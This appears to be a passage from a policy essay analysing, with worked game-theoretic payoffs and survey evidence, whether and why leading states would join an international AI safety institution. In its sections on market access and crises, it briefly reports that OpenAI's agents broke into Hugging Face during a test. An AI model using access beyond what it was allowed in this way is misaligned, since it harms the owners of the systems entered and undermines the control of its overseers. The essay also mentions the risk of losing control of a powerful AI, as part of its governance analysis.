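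A group of governments could use access to their markets as leverage by refusing to let a company sell a model until an approved tester had examined it. Suppose a developer expects 20 units of profit from those markets. If testing costs it 3 and the risk of leaked secrets costs another 5, it still gains 12 and will probably accept. If a single country worth 5 units makes the same demand, the costs exceed the profit and the developer does better by leaving. Acting together therefore gives governments leverage that signing a declaration doesn't. The group could also lower the developer's costs by accepting one set of tests everywhere.

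Restricting market access also works on Chinese companies, because they make little money from chatbots at home and, Graylin reports, get a growing share of their revenue from abroad. It works less well on open-weight models, which people can download even where the developer doesn't have permission to sell.

Market rules also do nothing about a model that a company is still using in-house. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any regulator could have made the company's access to customers conditional on its conduct. And governments may back down, as the EU arguably did this summer when it delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. The American government, which has told its testing centre to protect companies from burdensome foreign rules, would probably press for more delays.

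Market access still looks like the best of these forms of leverage, because governments already have the legal power to use it and can do so without breaking an alliance. If the EU, India and Japan adopted a common testing rule, it would be expensive for any developer to leave those markets to avoid it. But India and Japan did not sign the September call, and all three belong to Pax Silica.

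## Arguments that joining serves the leader's own interest

Followers have few good threats, so many people who want an AI safety institution try to persuade the leading state that joining would make it better off. Under the joining condition, the leader joins if the damage the institution prevents is at least as large as the part of the prize the leader gives up, so these advocates try to change the leader's estimates of those amounts.

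The leader that refused in the earlier example has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 units if it stays outside the institution, and would get half of the prize if it joined. A disaster would cost it 200 units, and joining would cut the risk from 10% to 5%. On average, joining would therefore prevent 10 units of damage but give up 24.5 units of the prize. The table shows how far each argument would have to change a single estimate to persuade this leader to join.

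| Argument | Estimate it tries to change | Change needed before the leader joins |
|---|---|---|
| A disaster would hurt the leader too | Risk of disaster outside, or the loss from one | Risk rises from 10% to about 15%, or loss from 200 to 490 |
| The lead will fade | Chance of winning alone | Falls from 80% to about 64% |
| Rivals may sabotage or attack | Chance of winning alone | A chance of just over one in five that sabotage ends the leader's project |
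| Independent tests win customers | Value of the prize inside | Rises by about 31% |
| Warnings prevent misunderstandings | Risk of disaster, with no prize given up | Any fall in risk, for a warning channel alone |

Several smaller changes could together be enough to make the leader join. With a 12% risk outside, a 75% chance of winning and a prize worth 10% more inside, the leader would join by a narrow margin.

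### Winning may not be worth it

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they take from people who want the United States to race. The first state to build superintelligence, in the usual sense rather than Trump's, would gain a decisive military advantage over all others. Governments also know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption. They argue that anyone who accepts both should be afraid of a race, for three reasons:

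- A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack it.
- An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if its developers lost control of it, and the sudden leap needed for such an advantage would leave them little time to work out how to control it.
- The few people in charge of the AI would have overwhelming power at home too, which would make a coup far more likely.

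A state has to survive all three dangers to win anything worth having. If it had an 80% chance of surviving each one, it would have only a 51% chance of surviving all three.

They conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their table mistakenly swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back the better choice whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low because mutual restraint is worth 10. If it were worth only 3, the threshold would be 50%, and if racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

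The paper itself raises the best objection. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. Katzke and Futerman reply that states can change the 20% figure. If an agreement with inspections cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%, the United States would do better to hold back.

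That reply depends on how well the inspections work. Its proponents expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, which would make it easier to verify. This is doubtful while companies train frontier models in much the same data centres they use to serve customers. The argument also gives officials no reason to join if they don't expect AI to be militarily decisive, and a leader who would personally control the technology might not count the concentration of power as a loss.

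*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has moved in this direction. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which he wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". His September 2026 essay called for slower development so that safety measures could catch up. The two positions are compatible if the American lead is long enough for the country to slow down and stay ahead. Anthropic would also benefit if its competitors had to slow down with it.

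### A lead that may not last

John Ikenberry's book *After Victory* (2001) examines how the winners of major wars, such as Britain in 1815 and the United States in 1945, built the postwar international order. A victorious state is at its most powerful just after the war and can expect to lose some of its advantage. Ikenberry argues that such a state can offer to limit its own power through institutions, and that weaker states will accept its rules in return. If the institutions last, they keep protecting its interests after its power declines.

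Applied to AI, the argument is that the United States should negotiate now, while others need what it has. Suppose rules agreed today would give it 60 units of benefit in each of two periods, for a total of 120. If its lead fades by the second period, staying out would give it 70 in the first and 40 in the second, for a total of 110, so it should sign.

However, an AI lead might grow, because AI systems could speed up the research that produces their successors. If this raised the second-period figure to 90, staying out would be worth 160. A leader unsure whether its lead would grow or fade should sign only if it thought there was at least an 80% chance that the lead would fade.

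Katzke and Futerman give two reasons to doubt that a lead would keep growing. Gradual improvements tend to spread to other countries, and a rival could steal the model weights at little cost, as Soviet spies stole information from the wartime atomic bomb project. General Groves's mistaken estimate that the US nuclear monopoly would last 20 years is another reason not to count on a long lead. But these arguments only raise doubt, and a leader may need to be 80% sure that its lead won't keep growing before joining is in its interest.

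Time is also a problem for Ikenberry's argument. The United States leads China by only months, whereas Intelsat's members took about four years to agree their permanent terms and bring them into force. A state that began negotiating today because it was ahead might lose its lead before the rules took effect. This favours an agreement that states can reach quickly, even if it covers very little.

### Rivals who fear being shut out

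In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state that saw a rival about to gain a permanent advantage in AI would try to sabotage the rival's project. They proposed a system of deterrence based on this threat, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If they are right, the leader is less likely to win alone than the leader thinks.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader. Rivals that can spy on its project can copy enough to keep pace, while rivals that can't may attack it. The leader could avoid both outcomes if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but power stations, chip orders and researchers are hard to hide. A rival might also hold off attacking because it expected to win, but it would expect that only in a race so close that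 neither side had time to spare for safety.

Some evidence suggests that rivals would behave like this. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to build very advanced AI, in which the states that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. But the game shows only what players think governments would do, and the players faced none of the risks of a real war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

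Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival might attack a data centre even in a country with nuclear weapons, because it might expect a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike to stay limited. A cyberattack seems much easier to imagine than a missile strike, because the attacker could deny responsibility.

A more awkward objection is that the argument may support deterrence rather than a shared institution. If each side can wreck the other's project, neither has to join an institution. But deterrence depends on knowing when a rival has gone far enough to trigger a response. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of superintelligence, responded to the proposal by listing changes it would need to meet the conditions for deterrence.

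Even governments that rely on deterrence have a use for a shared inspectorate, because it could reduce false alarms. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one large AI project in 20 is a real attempt at military dominance, and that a rival's spies flag 90% of these attempts but also 10% of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary companies. If inspectors cut the false alarm rate to 1%, about 83% of the alarms would be real.

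This argument works only if the rival that might attack is a member. An institution made up of the United States and its allies would give China more reason to fear being shut out.

### Customers who want an outside tester

Drug companies submit to outside tests partly because few people would buy medicines that only the maker had checked. The same reasoning suggests that foreigners would buy more American AI if someone other than the company or the American government had tested it. A leading state that joined a shared safety institution would then gain more from selling its AI abroad.

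Surveys suggest that leading states have a lack of trust to overcome. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the consultancy Public First. In 11 of those countries, a clear majority thought China was ahead of the United States on AI capability. However, being seen as the most capable did not make a country the most trusted.

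These surveys asked people whom they trusted, which is weak evidence about what they would buy. A ministry may well choose a cheap model over a trusted one, and many Chinese models are free to download. An American company could also get much of the benefit without a treaty by hiring a private auditor. On 29 September 2026, Trump and a group of AI executives signed an accord that includes external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

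Supporters can reply that a private American auditor is not independent of the American government, which matters to foreign buyers after the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June. But an international tester would not have helped those buyers during the shutdown either. A Canadian hospital can learn from a certificate that a model is safe, but not whether it will still work next month. Many buyers would value a promise of continued access more than a test, and Washington would find that promise harder to make.

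### Warnings that cost nothing to share

A quick warning over a hotline might stop a victim from treating an accident as an attack. Bessent's remarks about preventing misunderstandings with China rest on this argument, and The Straits Times reports that he also spoke of reconciling "the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". A hotline doesn't reduce what the leader stands to gain from its lead, so even a small fall in risk makes it worthwhile.

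The argument justifies very little beyond a hotline. A small measure can even weaken the case for a larger one. In the original example, the leader that would lose 500 units in a disaster only just joined, because joining prevented 25 units of expected damage and required it to give up 24.5. If a hotline first cuts the risk outside the institution from 10% to 9%, while the risk inside stays at 5%, joining prevents only 20 units of expected damage and requires the leader to give up 25.3, so it keeps the hotline and refuses to join.

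This would not happen if the hotline also made the institution more effective. Officials who run a hotline have to agree on what counts as an incident and learn whether the other side tells the truth, and any larger body would need that same agreement and knowledge. It is hard to say whether the September channel will do this, since the two presidents hadn't discussed definitions by late November.

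### What officials have answered

Trump first replied to these arguments by saying that the danger was small and the gains from winning were enormous. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he answered Amodei the day after the essay appeared. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", suggested that winning would help with the risks, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026), he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

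In terms of the joining condition, he was disputing the risk of disaster and valuing the prize very highly. He was also claiming that he could do the institution's job himself, as a national safeguard. Foreign governments can't rely on that safeguard, and Americans will have it only until his term ends in January 2029.

Trump's tone changed in November, when CBS's *60 Minutes* asked him whether the United States should accept the risks of AI to stay ahead of China. He called the risks manageable and said, "I don't mind guardrails", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. But he ruled out any regulation that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that he was willing to work on safeguards with the Democrats, who had just won the midterm elections.

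This answer is more useful than the one he gave in September because it contains a condition. If he objects to rules that slow only the United States, he should object less to rules that slow both countries equally. The problem would then be how to assure each country that the other is complying, and how to verify it.

Trump's claim that China has no guardrails is also partly wrong. He had told Fox News in a September interview, "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). But Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* says that China has adopted AI laws more aggressively than the United States, including requirements for public chatbots. Those laws may do little to slow a Chinese laboratory, so Trump could still be right about the race.

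China's leaders have endorsed cooperation more readily than the inspection it might require. Xi, who called in Shenzhen for closer coordination on AI safety, has also urged his country to "take the lead and win advantages" in AI, according to Perry World House. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a 2026 Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, says that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. It adds that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on its AI companies, since it can regulate them at home if it wants to. None of the five arguments fully answers that last point. The United States needs a treaty only for dangers that come from abroad, since it can protect itself from its own companies without one.

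### Do some arguments work better than others?

No large experiment seems to have compared these five arguments, or tested an argument from interest against one from fairness. The closest is an experiment by Zhang and Dafoe, described in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. It was part of a survey of 2,000 Americans (*Appendix C*) that the polling firm YouGov ran in June 2018. The researchers told everyone that an AI arms race was beginning. Some people then read one of three short articles: a call to stay ahead of China, a warning from Elon Musk that the race could cause a catastrophic war, or a similar warning with an appeal from the physicist Stephen Hawking to use AI for the good of all.

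Only the Musk article made much difference, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by a reported 27%. None of the articles much increased support for cooperating with China. The difference between the effects of Musk's and Hawking's warnings is odd, since both mentioned catastrophic war. People may have responded to the messenger, or Hawking's moral appeal may have weakened his warning. The difference could also be chance, because four equal groups would have had only 500 people each.

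Mentioning China can have the opposite effect. America's New Majority Project, an advocacy group, asked Americans about the pace of AI development, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the leader. The share who wanted development to go as fast as possible rose to 33%. The group calls this a 14% increase, which puts the starting share at 19% if it means percentage points, or about 29% if it means a proportional rise. The group had no comparison sample, so some of the change may have come from asking twice. In the same poll, 74% did not trust China's ruling party to keep an agreement to limit AI.

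A 2025 RAND survey helps explain this effect. In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would most trust to manage and operate the most capable AI systems. The most common single answer was "none of the above". More than half of those who chose another option picked a multinational or public-private partnership. Yet 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

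Each extra point of support for monitoring AI was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Each extra point of concern about Chinese dominance was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government, but had no clear association with choosing a multinational partnership. These correlations can't show how an argument would change people's choices, but they suggest that advocates of a shared institution should talk about safety and say less about China.

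Other surveys point the same way:

- Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports on a poll of Americans with the result in its title. A coalition of artists that wants AI regulation paid for the poll.
- In Pew Research Center (2026), a survey of 3,488 Americans, 22% said that being the world's leader in AI was not too important or not at all important.
- Li (2026), in *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals*, ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, but those who saw AI as socially beneficial trusted everyone more, including the rival.

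The largest studies tested the design of the rules instead of the argument for them. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of hypothetical proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation, but only about three points more likely to choose one with international rather than national rules. The two publics whose governments matter most were the least enthusiastic about an international body. Americans had no clear preference between international and national rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones.

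Effects this small would be hard to study. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a three-point difference between them, and more than 26,000 people to test all five arguments against a control group. Such a test would also measure the opinions of voters, not those of the few dozen officials and 100 senators who decide whether to sign a treaty.

### Waiting for a crisis

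Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that argument alone will persuade the leading states. They think cooperation may become possible only after an AI disaster makes inaction too harmful. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, which led to international safety conventions, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which produced new global banking rules. A crisis concentrates authority and weakens the people who normally block change, but only for a short time. Governments should therefore have draft treaties, technical means of shutting models down and diplomatic back-channels ready before one occurs.

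What governments did after the break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 allows a partial test.

| Response | Who takes part | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US review of frontier models, announced in June and made more formal later | The US government and American companies | Voluntary tests |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September | Two governments | Talks and warnings, with no agreed definition of an incident |
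| Call for control of frontier models, September | 22 political leaders | Nothing yet |
| Accord with AI companies, September | The US government and American companies | Internal and external reviews |

These steps gave no international body any power over a frontier developer. The American review may even make shared testing harder. Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), an opinionated account based on Axios reporting, says that the review covers only closed models, that companies limit their own employees' use of a new model for 30 days while officials examine it, and that the testing process is classified. Allies can't recognise test results if they aren't allowed to know how the tests work.

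The US-China channel is the best evidence for the Chatham House argument. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) notes that the announcement followed weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation. But Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to work together on guardrails, so they might have set up the channel anyway. Trump's change of tone in November came after an election defeat and four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Voters' worries about AI may have contributed to that defeat, but those worries were also about data centres and jobs.

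Supporters of the thesis can fairly say that these incidents were too small to count as a crisis, since nobody died and the systems most people rely on kept working. But if they dismiss every incident that doesn't produce a treaty as too small, no evidence could count against the thesis. Wilkinson and colleagues say that not every crisis leads to change, and cite the poorly coordinated response to COVID-19 as a warning. Their claim would be stronger if they said in advance how large a disaster they had in mind.

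An AI disaster might also differ from Chernobyl by making governments want the technology more. Chernobyl only showed them that badly run reactors were dangerous. If an AI system crippled a country's banks, governments would learn both that AI was dangerous and that it was a powerful weapon. In the joining condition, doubling both the loss from a disaster and the value of the prize leaves the decision unchanged, but if the prize grows faster than the loss, a leader that would have joined may refuse. Suppose the leader that only just joined comes to believe that a disaster would do 750 units of damage instead of 500, and that the prize is worth 200 units instead of 100. Joining would then prevent 37.5 units of damage but give up 49 units of the prize, so the leader would refuse.

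Preparing still seems worth the small effort. Draft rules and agreed definitions would be useful even if the crisis never came, and governments that had them would be less likely to accept whatever the leading state proposed in an emergency.

### What it costs to argue from interest

Negotiators who appeal to a leader's self-interest often have to offer it a larger share of the benefits. The leader in the table refuses half of the prize but would join for about 65% of it, so negotiators will be tempted to offer 65%. Intelsat's founders did something similar when they accepted an American majority. A safety institution with similar terms might protect other states from accidents but give them very little say.

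An agreement based on interest can also lapse when a new government judges that interest differently. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office, though neither the technology nor the country's position had changed much that day. His own fuller order came more than 16 months later. A treaty would be harder to undo than an order, but an administration that no longer believed in it could cut its funding or send officials who blocked everything.

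The greatest danger is that officials may remember the premise of these arguments and forget the conclusion. The first and third arguments rest on the premise that superintelligence would bring decisive military power, which is also the main reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise in order to argue against a race. A commission that advises Congress on China already favoured racing in 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Arguments about shared warnings carry much less of this risk, because they don't depend on how powerful AI will become.

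### The case from fairness

Some advocates prefer an argument that doesn't depend on what the leader stands to gain. They hold that people who bear a risk should have some say over it, so countries exposed to the risks of frontier AI should have a say in how developers test it, whether or not the United States would benefit. This argument doesn't require estimating the chance of winning a race, and it would apply equally to China if China took the lead.

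The argument also has a practical version, which is that people comply more readily with rules they consider legitimate. Lundgren and Tallberg make this point about regulation in general. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv showed pairs of proposed international agreements to 45,135 people in six countries, including the United States and China, to test which features they preferred. The proposals varied in how many countries took part, who wrote them and who would enforce them. Taking the six countries together, people preferred features of a body that no single state controls. They most strongly preferred agreements with many participating countries, and they preferred the UN to lead rather than the United States, China or the EU.

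Leading states have rarely given up much for the sake of fairness. The United States rejected the "common heritage" rules for seabed mining, and in the ozone talks its officials mainly weighed American costs and benefits.

But fairness can change the leader's calculation by changing how followers behave. If followers consider the institution legitimate, more of them may report incidents honestly and enforce its rules, which would make it better at preventing disasters. Suppose this cut the risk inside the institution from 5% to 3%. The leader in the table would still refuse, because it would give up 23.5 units to prevent 14 units of damage. The leader that only narrowly preferred to join would now prevent 35 units of damage while giving up the same 23.5. It could let its share of the prize fall from 50% to about 39% and still prefer to join, because the lower risk would be worth more to it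 than the share it gave up. However, nobody has measured how much legitimacy would reduce the risk from AI.
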